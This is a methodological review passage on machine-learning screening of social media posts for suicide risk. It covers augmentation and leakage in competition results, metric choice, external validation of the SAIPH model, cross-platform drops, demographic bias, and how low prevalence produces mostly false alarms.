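In *Su-RoBERTa* (2024), Tank, Mehta and colleagues generated new posts with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They aimed to increase the number of Attempt posts from 41 to 190 but stopped at 82 because the quality fell so much. They compared their finished system with a simpler classifier, not with the same system trained without the generated posts, so their results don't show whether those posts helped. Newer models write far better than GPT-2, but Shelat and colleagues found in 2026 that generated training data never helped.

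Collecting more real posts adds new people to the data. Yang and colleagues used language models to label 3,722 extra sequences, and the 186 labelled Attempt raise the number of Attempt sequences by 53%. But the new sequences are almost as unbalanced as the old ones, so adding them alone raises the share at Attempt only from 4.7% to 4.8%.

Lovitt and colleagues used their own models to label 1,500 further posts. The usual method is to keep a model's most confident labels, but almost all of those belonged to the largest class. They therefore kept the most confident quarter within each predicted level, then repeated the process with the remaining posts. Five models voted on every post. Two people checked the 444 posts on which the models disagreed and found that 35% of those labels were wrong.

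| Training data | Macro F1 | F1 on Attempt | Sensitivity for Attempt | Sensitivity for Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 posts with human labels | 0.599 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.664 |
| The same plus 1,500 with model labels | 0.701 | 0.589 | 0.581 | 0.574 |
| The same after people checked 444 labels | 0.745 | 0.720 | 0.683 | 0.605 |

The human checks account for about half of the improvement on Attempt, though they covered less than a third of the new posts. But the final model recognised fewer Indicator posts, so it rated more people at the lowest level too high.

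Lovitt and colleagues tested only on posts with human labels, which makes these results more credible than most. But each test contained only about eight Attempt posts, so finding one more raised sensitivity by 12 percentage points. The test posts had also helped to train most of the models that labelled the extra posts, so information about the correct answers could have leaked into the new training data. Any leak was probably small, because the final model's weighted F1 on the competition's hidden test was 0.746, close to its accuracy of 0.760 in their own tests.

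### Did augmentation raise macro F1 from 0.354 to 0.510?

Yang and colleagues report a much larger gain. With the paraphrases and the extra sequences, their macro F1 rose from 0.354 to 0.510 and their QWK from 0.241 to 0.469. They present this as evidence that augmentation reduces the imbalance.

But the two scores come from different test data. The researchers tested the first model on the original data and the second on the augmented data, which include text that language models wrote or labelled. In both cases, they divided the dataset into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four.

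Changing the mix of risk levels in the test data can raise F1 even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model finds half of the Attempt cases and wrongly rates 5% of everyone else as Attempt. On the original data, it would find 174 of the 348 Attempt cases and raise 352 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.40 on Attempt. If we added three paraphrases of each Attempt sequence to the test data and the model did equally well on them, it would find 696 of 1,392 cases with the same 352 false alarms. Its F1 on Attempt would rise to 0.57, and its macro F1 would rise by about 0.04.

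Paraphrases of the same sequence can also appear in both the training and test data. Yang and colleagues kept the mix of risk levels the same in all five parts, but they describe no step to keep versions of the same sequence together. If they assigned the sequences at random after adding the paraphrases, the chance that at least one of a test sequence's three other versions was in the training data is 1 − (1/5)³, or about 99%. A model could then label a test sequence correctly by matching it to a slightly reworded version in its training data.

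Sequences by the same user raise a similar problem, because people tend to keep writing about the same circumstances in the same style. For this reason, *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* and *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, in the 2026 Cup, kept all posts by one person on the same side of every split. Yang and colleagues don't mention grouping the data by user.

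One result fits this kind of leak. On the augmented data, Yang and colleagues' model had a higher macro F1 (0.509) than weighted F1 (0.487), which means that it tended to do better on the rarer levels. The rarest level is normally among the hardest to learn, but it is also the one with the paraphrases. The result could also have arisen without a leak, because the class weights favour rare levels and Attempt posts may be easier to recognise. In the 2024 data, Pokrywka and colleagues found that Attempt posts averaged 339 words, against 174 for all posts.

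The labels may also have become easier to predict, because several language models following the same instructions probably apply them more uniformly than human annotators do, and the model is scored on how well it matches their labels. Those instructions use the Attempt label only for past attempts, whereas the paper's main definition also includes an explicit intention to make one.

Some of the gain may well be real, since Lovitt and colleagues also improved their results with extra posts under a stricter test. To measure it, Yang and colleagues would have to add the new material only to the training data, then test both versions on the same original sequences from users who appear nowhere in that data.

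### Correcting the probabilities

Weighting or duplicating rare examples also inflates the probabilities a model gives to rare levels. The original data has about one Attempt case for every ten Ideation cases. If training gives the two levels equal total weight, it treats them as equally common, and the model's odds for Attempt over Ideation become about ten times too high.

If the developer knows the true shares, there is a simple correction. Multiply each probability by the level's true share divided by its share in training (including the effect of any weights), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

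corrected p_i = p_i × (true_i / training_i) / Σ_k [p_k × (true_k / training_k)]

Suppose a model trained with 25% of its examples at each of the four risk levels gives Mara the probabilities in the second column, and the true share of each level is the same as in the original dataset.

| Level | Model's probability | True share / training share | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
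| Indicator | 0.10 | 0.336 / 0.25 = 1.34 | 0.134 | 0.18 |
| Ideation | 0.20 | 0.479 / 0.25 = 1.92 | 0.383 | 0.51 |
| Behavior | 0.30 | 0.138 / 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.166 | 0.22 |
| Attempt | 0.40 | 0.047 / 0.25 = 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.10 |

The correction lowers the probability of Attempt from 40% to 10% and makes Ideation the most likely level. This need not undo the benefit of rebalancing. If underestimating risk is three times as bad as overestimating it, as in the earlier example, the cut-off is 25%. The best output is then Behavior, because the chance that Mara is above Ideation (32%) exceeds the cut-off and the chance that she is above Behavior (10%) does not. With the uncorrected probabilities, the best output would be Attempt. A developer who rebalances the training data and then weights errors unequally without this correction allows for the danger of missed cases twice.

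The correction assumes that rebalancing changed only how common each risk level is, not what the posts at that level are like. Paraphrased and generated posts can violate that assumption. Focal loss distorts probabilities differently, by pulling confident predictions towards the middle. With two equally weighted classes and γ = 2, a model that minimised focal loss perfectly would output about 0.69 when the true probability was 0.90. The correction can't fix this, so the developer has to compare predictions with outcomes on separate data and adjust the predictions. The correction also needs the true share of each risk level among the people the system will screen, where high-risk cases will be far rarer than in a dataset from a crisis forum.

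Averaging several models can also shift probabilities. Shelat and colleagues chose their cut-offs using single models, then applied them to the averaged scores of five models, which covered a narrower range. Correcting this mismatch raised their macro F1 for risk and protective factors by 0.014, more than any other change to their finished system.

### Weighted and macro F1 in the IEEE BigData Cups

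In Yang and colleagues' original data, Attempt has a weight of 4.7% in weighted F1 and 25% in macro F1, so weighted F1 mainly reflects performance on the common levels. If a model's F1 on Attempt fell from 0.50 to 0 and nothing else changed, weighted F1 would fall by 0.02 and macro F1 by 0.13.

The choice between weighted and macro F1 can change which model ranks first. On the augmented data, Transformer-HAN scored higher than Yang and colleagues' model on weighted F1 (0.503 to 0.487) but lower on macro F1 (0.491 to 0.509).

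The Cups have mostly used weighted F1. For the 2026 Cup, the organisers, Li and colleagues, proposed macro F1 for risk levels because finding high-risk cases is clinically critical. But Li, Li and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, and other entrants report that the official measure was weighted F1.

| Edition | What teams predicted | Attempt share in labelled data | Weighted F1 for risk level |
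|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The level of a given post | 8.2% | 0.761 for the winner, 0.550 for the last of 13 finalists |
| 2025 | The level of a user's next post | 4.7% | 0.44 for one entry, by Choi and Fan |
| 2026 | The level of a given post | 7.0% | 0.820 for the entry by Shelat and colleagues, third of 53 overall |

The 2025 result, from *Towards Interpretable Suicide Risk Prediction* (Choi and Fan, 2025), is for the final test data. It is only slightly better than the 0.31 for always answering "Ideation". Forecasting the risk level of an unseen post is harder than rating a post the model can read, so the low score does not mean that models got worse that year.

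Small differences in the 2024 ranking mean little. Lovitt and colleagues report that the final test set had 100 posts, of which only about eight would be labelled Attempt if the mix matched the training data. Their fourth-placed entry was 1.5 percentage points behind the winner, a gap of one or two posts. The entry by Tank and colleagues scored 0.613 on a preliminary test and 0.698 on the final one. Pokrywka and colleagues came second using three fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, then a leading language model, without correcting for the imbalance.

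In 2026, the best system in *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* combined two large language models without class weights and had a weighted F1 of 0.840. A much smaller MentalRoBERTa trained with class weights had 0.764. The comparison doesn't measure how much class weights would have helped the larger models, but it suggests that the choice of model can matter more than how the imbalance is corrected.

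A small change in an average score can hide larger changes in the number of high-risk posts a model finds. In *Beyond Risk Prediction*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) let their model read up to 640 tokens of a post instead of 384. Weighted F1 rose only from 0.790 to 0.805, but the model found 79 of the 114 Attempt posts instead of 67. It also found eight fewer of the 391 Behavior posts. Much of the gain on Attempt may have been due to chance. When they averaged three runs of the shorter version and used the longer one only for posts that exceeded 384 tokens, the number of Attempt posts found rose only from 71 to 73.

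Macro F1 can also hide a complete failure on the highest risk level. In the tests by Lovitt and colleagues, BERT and a biomedical version of it both had a macro F1 of 0.434, although BERT found no Attempt posts and the biomedical version found about a quarter of them. The scores were equal because BERT had a higher average F1 on the other three levels.

When there are only two classes, macro F1 may not show whether a model flags everyone or no one. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, tested models on 75 calls, 39 of them from people who had told the operator of a wish to be dead or of non-specific suicidal thoughts. A model that flagged no callers would have a macro F1 of 0.32, and one that flagged them all would have 0.34. Sensitivity and specificity would clearly distinguish the first model, which would miss everyone at risk,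 from the second, which would not help the operator decide whom to attend to first.

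## Do the results hold up on new people and other platforms?

Most of the scores so far come from test posts that researchers collected with the training posts, from the same forum and under the same labelling rules. A platform needs a model that works on people whose posts were not used to build it, and who may write differently next year or use another site, but few studies have tested this.

### From training data to a prospective trial

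Researchers can test a model in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Fit to the training data: they score the model on the people they built it with. A flexible model can do well simply by memorising them.
2. Cross-validation: they test on each part of the data in turn after training on the other parts.
3. Held-out users: they set aside some people with all their posts and test on them only once the model is finished.
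4. External validation: they test the finished model on people from another source, such as a different platform, country or survey.
5. Prospective trial: they run the system as people post, then follow those people to see who comes to harm and whether screening helped.

Cross-validation makes good use of small samples, but it overstates a model's performance if researchers try several models and report the best. Vongtangton and Goebert compared six kinds of model on their 142 Instagram users and chose the most sensitive one with an acceptable PPV. They used the same users to choose the model and to estimate its sensitivity, so the reported 52% is probably a little too high.

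External validation doesn't make up for weak labels, because a model could pass it on a second set of annotated posts without anyone learning whether the writers were suicidal. None of the 18 studies that García-Martínez and colleagues reviewed reports results from a prospective trial. The closest is the project by Liu and colleagues, who combined automatic detection with outreach to Chinese social media users, but they set out to test whether this was feasible and acceptable, not whether it prevented harm.

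### Keeping users and dates apart

Leakage means that the training data contain information about some of the test answers, as may have happened with the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues added. It can also happen when one user's posts appear in both the training and test sets. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites research on identifying who wrote a text, in which this kind of overlap raised scores by 5 to 10 percentage points. The effect on suicide risk scores could be larger or smaller.

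Copies of a post cause the same problem. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) warns that reposts and slightly altered versions can end up in both the training and test data. It also cites Hammad and Rababah, who showed that cutting posts into segments and oversampling them before dividing the data can put pieces of one post in both sets. Dividing the data by user before any oversampling keeps those pieces together, but finding reposts requires a separate search for near-duplicates.

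Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, do make sure that no user appears in both the training and test sets. Sahandi, Pahlavan Yousefkhani and colleagues (2025), in *WET*, report an accuracy of 99% on 125,754 tweets collected with 90 keywords. They describe an 80/20 split of the tweets but no step to keep each user's tweets together. Another weakness is that they used a sentiment tool to help decide which tweets to label as suicidal, then gave the model that tool's scores as part of its input.

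Testing a model on people who weren't in its training data doesn't show whether it will keep working over time. If those people are chosen at random, the training and test posts can come from the same month, and the model can rely on how people wrote that month. A live system always analyses posts written after its training data, so researchers should train on earlier posts by one group of people and test on later posts by another.

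Ahmed and colleagues held back four years of later data to test their forecasts of who would join a mental health community. Their model, which combined text with posting activity, had a C-index of 0.823 in cross-validation and 0.856 on the later data. The score didn't fall, which is encouraging, but the model's inputs also reveal the length of a user's record. This weakness, discussed earlier, could have inflated both scores.

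### What the 2026 review found

In 2020, *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* reviewed 75 studies and concluded that the field had no standard process for judging validity. García-Martínez and colleagues were later able to use PROBAST+AI, a standard checklist for prediction models. Researchers use it to rate the risk that a study's choice of participants, predictors, outcome or analysis has biased its results. García-Martínez and colleagues judged 13 of the 18 studies to be at high risk of bias and the other five at unclear risk.

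A high rating means that a study's methods could easily have distorted the reported performance, most often by making the model look too good. It doesn't prove that the model is useless. The analysis was the weakest area, with 11 studies at high risk because of problems such as small samples, no independent validation, possible leakage and little attention to calibration. The choice of predictors raised almost no concern.

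The reviewers also used the checklist to judge whether each study's participants and outcome matched the intended use. They had serious concerns about 14 studies, mainly because the participants differed from ordinary social media users or because the outcome was a label on a post. They had low concern about only two studies. One, by Cheng and colleagues, surveyed Weibo users, and the other tested SAIPH, the Twitter model, against survey answers.

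The review excluded conference papers and models without psychological features, so it doesn't cover most of the Reddit competitions. ChatGPT made preliminary ratings of the studies, and two reviewers checked them. Another team might have rated some studies differently, but it would have had to overlook a lot of problems to rate many of them favorably.

### Why scores fall when researchers ask the account holders

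The highest scores come from collections of labelled text. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) cites F1 scores of about 93 to 99% on its four datasets, one of them for suicidal ideation. In the review, Gharat and colleagues, Buddhitha and Inkpen, and Rehman and colleagues report an AUC above 0.9 on labelled text. Scores are much lower for Kim and colleagues, Badian and colleagues, Ophir and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues, who, like Vongtangton and Goebert, asked account holders about their own suicide risk.

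| Study | Data | Source of the correct answer | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gharat and colleagues | 57,306 texts, about half suicidal | Existing labels on the texts | 0.995 |
| Buddhitha and Inkpen | 638 Reddit users, half of them urgent cases | Existing labels based on posts | 0.95 |
| Rehman and colleagues | 17,200 posts from two benchmark collections | Existing labels | 0.944 |
| Vongtangton and Goebert | 142 Instagram users | Survey | 0.76 |
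| Kim and colleagues | 975 South Korean women and girls | Survey | 0.74 |
| Badian and colleagues | 841 users, images only | C-SSRS answers | 0.72 |
| Ophir and colleagues | 1,002 Facebook users | C-SSRS answers | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 117 Weibo users who had communicated suicidal thoughts there | Suicide Probability Scale | 0.61 |

The two groups of studies measure different things. Annotators read the same text as the model, so it has all the information that determined their labels, but the posts may contain no trace of a person's questionnaire answers. Suppose half of the suicidal people in a study show no sign of it online, and a model perfectly recognises the other half. It would rank the recognisable half above every non-suicidal participant and the rest no better than chance. Its AUC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and it could reach a sensitivity of 50% with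 no false alarms.

The real models do worse than that. Badian and colleagues report a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 83%, and Vongtangton and Goebert report the same sensitivity with a specificity of 92%. Still, the example shows that an AUC of about 0.75 may be near the limit of what posts can reveal.

In the Weibo study, suicidal posts and high questionnaire scores overlapped only partly. Of about 190 users with a high score on the Suicide Probability Scale, only 51 had communicated suicidal thoughts on Weibo. Of the 117 users who had communicated such thoughts, 66 did not have a high score. A system that found every suicidal post would therefore have missed nearly three quarters of the high scorers, and more than half of the users it flagged would not have had a high score.

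Small samples and the mismatch between a single questionnaire and years of posts probably add to the gap. Leakage may raise some of the high scores, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Rehman and colleagues kept users strictly separate and still reached 0.944. Their study is one of the five that were not rated high-risk, and the other four relied on participants' own answers.

The high scores are a reasonable guide for a platform that wants to sort posts for its moderators, if its posts resemble the test data. A platform that wants to identify which users are suicidal should expect results closer to those in the bottom half of the table.

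### SAIPH: from suicidal tweets to survey answers

SAIPH (Suicide Artificial Intelligence Prediction Heuristic) is one of the few models tested against both kinds of evidence. Its developers wanted to identify people before they tweeted about suicide, so they looked for psychological states that often accompany suicidal thoughts. *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* describes the model's nine small neural networks, which score each tweet for burden, loneliness, stress, anxiety, insomnia, hopelessness or depression.

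To train each network, the developers searched Twitter for words related to the state it was meant to detect and kept tweets that a sentiment tool rated as negative and subjective. This filter removed tweets about being hopelessly in love, for example. The comparison tweets were equally subjective but positive, so a network could do well in training by recognising negative language in general. When the developers tested the networks on statements adapted from psychological questionnaires, the average AUC was only 0.68, although at least one network for each state scored above 0.70.

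A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, then turned these scores and the sentiment ratings into one risk score per tweet. The developers trained it on 283 people who a psychiatrist confirmed had tweeted about suicidal thoughts, and 2,655 others. To balance the groups, they trained ten forests, each on all 283 and an equal number of the others, and averaged the results.

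Researchers tested SAIPH on another 277 people who had tweeted about suicidal thoughts and nearly 3,000 who had not. SAIPH used only tweets posted at least a day before each suicidal tweet, so its predictions couldn't rely on the suicidal tweet itself.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| All 830 suicidal tweets | 0.88 |
| Only people with a single suicidal tweet | 0.80 |
| Trained on data from before August 2018, tested on later data | 0.83 |
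| Sentiment alone, without the rest of the model | 0.74 |
| Survey answers in two new groups | 0.71 to 0.87 |

The 0.88 depends heavily on people who had tweeted about suicidal thoughts more than once, since they wrote 698 of the 830 tweets. The developers ignored the week after any earlier suicidal tweet, but people may keep writing about the same crisis for longer than that. For finding people who have not yet tweeted about suicidal thoughts, 0.80 is more relevant. The main test also had equal numbers of users from each month on both sides, to cancel out the effects of seasons and news. A working system's users would not be balanced this way, so the 0.83 from the split by date is a better guide to its performance.

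SAIPH is better at identifying who will tweet about suicidal thoughts than when. Its AUC was 0.84 with tweets from the three weeks up to the day before, and still at least 0.75 with tweets from four months earlier. Its developers conclude that a high average score may not be enough to tell when someone is at risk, so they also looked for peaks relative to each person's usual pattern. Ahmed and colleagues cite another model, which ranked Reddit users by how soon they would first post on r/SuicideWatch. Its C-index was 0.51, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

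The developers also examined whether scores were linked to suicide deaths. In the Twitter histories of nine celebrities who had died by suicide, high scores tended to cluster about 20 days before the death. Without similar histories from celebrities who had not died by suicide, we can't tell how often such clusters would be false alarms. In 92 US counties, average scores in 2019 correlated weakly with suicide rates in 2017. County averages may be useful for public health planning, but they can't identify the people at risk.

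All these tests except the ones on deaths use a tweet as the outcome, so the comparison group may well have included people who were suicidal but never tweeted about it. To address this, Kaminsky, McQuaid and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media*, compared SAIPH scores with survey answers from two groups of people who had agreed to share their tweets. The groups were 159 students at Carleton University in Ottawa (average age 19) and 307 respondents to a Canadian survey about COVID-19 (average age 49). In both, the outcome was the answer to a single question about suicidal thoughts in the past week, scored from 0 to 3.

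Kaminsky and colleagues urge caution about the AUCs of 0.71 to 0.87, which look as good as the original result. Few people gave high answers, and some of those who did had hardly tweeted in the days before the survey. If five of about 200 people had given the highest answer, an AUC of 0.80 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.56 (nearly useless) to 1 (perfect).

Kaminsky and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a different analysis, which used the full range of answers and accounted for how often people tweeted. In both groups, higher SAIPH scores averaged over 12 to 16 days of tweets went with stronger suicidal thoughts, and the link was stronger for people who tweeted more. In the COVID-19 group, the link was not significant for most shorter periods. The researchers tried many periods without correcting for the number of tests, so the best results may be partly due to chance. Judging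 by their statistics, only about 99 of the 159 students had tweeted in the 12 days before the survey.

SAIPH scores were associated with perceived stress but not with depression or anxiety, even though the model contains networks for both. This suggests that the networks don't quite measure what they are named for. Changes in the scores over two weeks or less correlated only weakly (0.27) with changes in suicidal thoughts, and only 35 of the 109 people followed over time reported any change in those thoughts.

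These results count as external validation because the test used new people and an outcome measured outside Twitter. They make it likely that SAIPH detects something related to suicidal thoughts, even in people who weren't selected for tweeting about suicide. They don't establish what share of suicidal people it would find at a given cut-off. SAIPH's own research group also ran the test, on the same platform and in the first year of the pandemic, when people's lives and posts were unusual.

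### Moving to another platform

A model's performance on one platform is a poor guide to its performance on another. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, found that depression models performed substantially worse when moved between platforms. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested models trained on online signs of a diagnosis. The models did well on data with the same signs, but poorly on patients whose mental health conditions had been clinically confirmed.

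In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) also found a large drop in performance on other platforms. They trained four language models on 35,556 posts from Kaggle to classify posts as depression, anxiety, stress or normal. On other posts from the same collection, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99. On Reddit comments, it fell to about 0.64 for two of the models. The other two had already been trained on data from the same Reddit collection, yet reached only 0.69 and 0.70. On tweets, all four scored about 0.60. A program that called every Reddit comment normal would have been right about 81% of the time, compared with 75 to 79% for the four models.

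Part of the drop comes from differences in labelling and post length rather than from the platforms themselves. The Reddit and Twitter data were labelled for emotions, and Pall and Yadav converted those labels, counting an angry comment as stress and a disappointed one as depression. The training posts were also much longer, averaging 118 words, compared with 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. To measure the effect of the platform alone, researchers would have to label similar posts from each site under the same rules.

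The models also became far too confident. On tweets, one of them was right 46% of the time, while its average confidence was probably about 97%. Pall and Yadav removed 88% of the calibration error with temperature scaling, which softens all the probabilities by the same factor. But the AUC stayed almost unchanged, because temperature scaling doesn't make a model any better at telling posts apart.

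Further training on a few hundred labelled examples from the new platform did much more, raising the AUC by 0.22 on average. The models learned both the new labels and the new style of writing from those examples, so the gain may be smaller where the labels stay the same. The finding is still encouraging, because a platform could label a few hundred of its own posts in days. It would then need a separate sample to check the result.

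### Who is missing from the data?

Only eight of the 18 studies in the 2026 review directly reported basic demographic details. Where studies gave gender, women made up 63% to 100% of participants, although men are more likely to die by suicide. Only seven of the 36 depression studies in *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* gave participants' sex.

In the SAIPH study, software estimated users' sex and age from their names, pictures and profile descriptions. SAIPH's AUC was 0.88 for men and 0.85 for women, which suggests that it ranks people about equally well within each group. Even with identical AUCs, though, a single cut-off would miss a larger share of the men at risk than of the women if men's scores ran a little lower at every level of risk. Researchers need to report sensitivity and specificity for each group at the cut-off they intend to use.

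Age made a clearer difference. SAIPH became less accurate as users' estimated age rose from 20 to 45, and county scores correlated with suicide rates only in age groups below 45. The developers attribute this to who uses Twitter and suggest training on more posts by older people. They had no data on users' race or ethnicity.

General-purpose language models may also rate the same post differently depending on the writer's stated identity. *HALF* (2025) sets out a way to test this on posts about suicide. A language model removes any clues to the writer's gender, ethnicity or age, and the researchers then add 18 different combinations of these traits to the same text. If the predicted risk changes, only the added description can have caused it. But this method can't detect whether a model misreads the way a particular group writes, because the rest of the wording is the same in every version.

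The available results come from related fields. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) gave hospital notes to OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model rated the risk higher for women than for men and higher for Black patients than for white patients, by an average of 3.6% and 4.3% respectively. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) collected 19,800 answers from 11 leading models to emergency scenarios in English and Mandarin. Bias appeared mainly when the severity of the incident was unclear. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin, and racial bias was stronger in English.

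If suicide screening follows the same pattern, explicit statements of intent would get similar ratings whoever wrote them, and bias would affect the vague posts that are already hardest to judge. A platform also couldn't assume that a model checked in English would be fair in another language.

### Other languages, new slang and silence

Accuracy varies between languages too. Ma and colleagues tested models on 75 Arabic helpline calls and found that results depended strongly on the model and the category of risk. Several of the models they trained, including one made for Arabic, flagged every caller. Translating the calls into English could preserve performance, which would let services use existing English models, but they caution that this needs testing on other data. Seventy-five calls from one service are also too few to show which expressions of distress translation loses.

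Slang and irony cause errors even within one language. SAIPH's search excluded a common exclamation about wanting to die because people often use it when embarrassed. This avoids many false alarms but can miss someone who means it. Such rules also become outdated as slang changes and people invent new terms to get around moderation.

News can shift everyone's scores at once. In September and October 2019, eight days of tweets were enough for SAIPH's county averages to correlate with suicide rates. In August, just after several mass shootings in the US, it took 16 days. A fixed cut-off could flag many more people after such an event, although some of the extra distress would be real.

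A model's score can also fall over time because the labels have gone out of date. *Then and Now* (2022) raises this problem for depression datasets that apply a single self-disclosed diagnosis to posts written over a long period. If someone recovers and a model correctly stops flagging their posts, its score will fall because those posts are still labelled as depressed.

More testing on text will not help with distress that people never put into words. *Beyond text* points out that text-based methods also depend on explicit suicidal expressions and often miss a person's behaviour and relationships. Images are one alternative. Badian and colleagues used 177,220 images and no text, and their AUC of 0.72 is close to the results from text in the other studies of recruited participants. But only 30% of the people their model flagged were at high risk, compared with 11% of the whole sample.

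## How many false alarms and missed cases would a real population produce?

Because PPV falls as suicidal people become rarer in the group screened, a model that does well in a study can still produce mostly false alarms when a platform runs it on everyone. Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that would be correct:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

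The numerator is the share of all users who are at risk and flagged. The denominator adds the share who are flagged but not at risk.

SAIPH, the Twitter model, had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78.9% at the cut-off that gave the best combination of the two, according to *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation*. At those rates, screening 100,000 users would produce the following results.

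| Prevalence | People at risk | Correct flags | Missed cases | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 18,990 | 29.6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20,889 | 3.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 21,098 | 0.04% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because most users are not at risk in any of the three cases. About 10% of American adolescents report serious thoughts of suicide over a year. The share who have them in a particular week must be lower, so the 1% row may be more realistic for a system meant to find people in danger now. The last row is close to the share of the general population who die by suicide in a year. It probably overstates how well SAIPH would perform, because SAIPH was trained to predict tweets about suicidal thoughts and its sensitivity for deaths is unknown.

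SAIPH's developers give people who score above the cut-off a 42.4% probability of being suicidal. By Bayes' rule, that would require about 16% of the people screened to be suicidal, nearly twice the share in the developers' own test.

At 1% prevalence, finding everyone at risk instead of 80% of them would raise the PPV only from 3.7% to 4.6%. For half of the flags to be correct at 80% sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 99.2%.

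A high rate of correct negative results can make a system look better than it is. At 1% prevalence, 99.7% of the people it doesn't flag would not be at risk, but 99% of all users would not be at risk even before screening. *Identification of Suicidal Ideation in the Canadian Community Health Survey* makes the same point about its own model, whose negative results were almost always correct.

### When specificity changes too

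The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every population, but they may differ. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Cerebral, an American telehealth company, that searches patients' messages to clinicians for possible crises, including suicidal thoughts, self-injury and domestic violence. In the first test, 33% of the messages involved crises and the PPV was 35%. During a month of live use, only about 0.5% did, yet the PPV rose to 66%.

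Bayes' rule still holds, because specificity rose enough between the first test and live use to outweigh the fall in prevalence. To get enough crises for the first test, the researchers included messages that patients sent in the week before a known crisis. Many of these were bleak without being crises, and the system wrongly flagged 88% of the non-crisis messages in that test. Live messages were often about appointments or medication. Filtering with a list of 275 words and phrases removed 90% of live messages before the model scored the rest, and the published figures imply false alarms on about 0.3% of all non-crisis messages.

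Sensitivity in live use is less certain. Swaminathan and colleagues report 97.5%, but give two counts of the crisis messages that the word list removed, four and 28. If 28 is right, sensitivity was about 93%. In either case, a crisis counted as missed only if a staff member noticed and reported it.

A social media platform would therefore have to measure specificity on its own ordinary posts. Its specificity may be lower than Cerebral's, because public posts contain more jokes, song lyrics and arguments about the news than messages to a clinician do.

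### What a year of weekly scans adds

Suppose a system wrongly flags only 1% of people not at risk each week. If every week were independent of the others, the chance that such a person would get at least one flag within a year is

1 − 0.99^52 = 0.41

Among 99,000 people not at risk, that is about 40,000. With SAIPH's false-alarm rate of 21.1%, 61% would get a flag within four weeks.

In reality, a person's weekly scores are not independent. Someone who writes dark poetry or is going through a long divorce will tend to score high week after week, while someone who posts only about gardening will almost never score high. SAIPH's accuracy months ahead of a suicidal tweet also suggests that its scores partly reflect lasting differences between people. Kaminsky and colleagues use this persistence in a tool that forecasts a person's next-day SAIPH score from their earlier scores.

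When people's scores persist from week to week, the same number of false alarms is spread over fewer people. A false alarm rate of 1% a week among 99,000 people produces about 51,500 false alarms a year. If each week were independent, most of the people flagged would be flagged only once that year, whereas if scores never changed, the same 990 people would be flagged every week. A platform could suppress repeat flags, but it might then miss the week when one of those people really was in danger.

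Repeated scans can also find more of the people at risk. If each week's results were independent, a system that finds half of them each week would find 94% within four weeks. The real figure would again be lower, because the system would keep missing people who never write about their distress.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

The largest body of evidence on predicting suicidal behaviour comes from medicine. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Most of the models used health records, insurance claims or national registers, not social media posts. The models predicted suicide deaths or hospital-treated self-harm. The review excluded studies that looked only at suicidal ideation or relied on self-reports.

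Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95% across outcomes and study designs. The 82% comes from case-control studies, in which researchers select people who have harmed themselves and a comparison group, a design that tends to overstate accuracy. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, sensitivity was 45% or 46%, so the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die.

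To compare populations, Spittal and colleagues used the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is at risk by this number. The pooled ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9, compared with 3.8 for SAIPH, which predicts a different outcome. With a ratio of 10, the PPV would be:

- 0.1% for suicide within a year in the general population (prevalence 0.01%)
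- 17% for suicide within a year of hospital treatment for self-harm (2%)
- 66% for repeat self-harm within a year of such treatment (16%)

Even the higher figures overstate the models' usefulness, because a warning is most useful over days or weeks. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients are treated for self-harm within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the models achieved, the PPV at that four-week rate would be 30%.

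Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models' accuracy is too low for screening or for deciding which patients to prioritise for treatment. They found that the models met one of 12 standard criteria for a screening programme and partly met another. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm and offering all of them effective aftercare.

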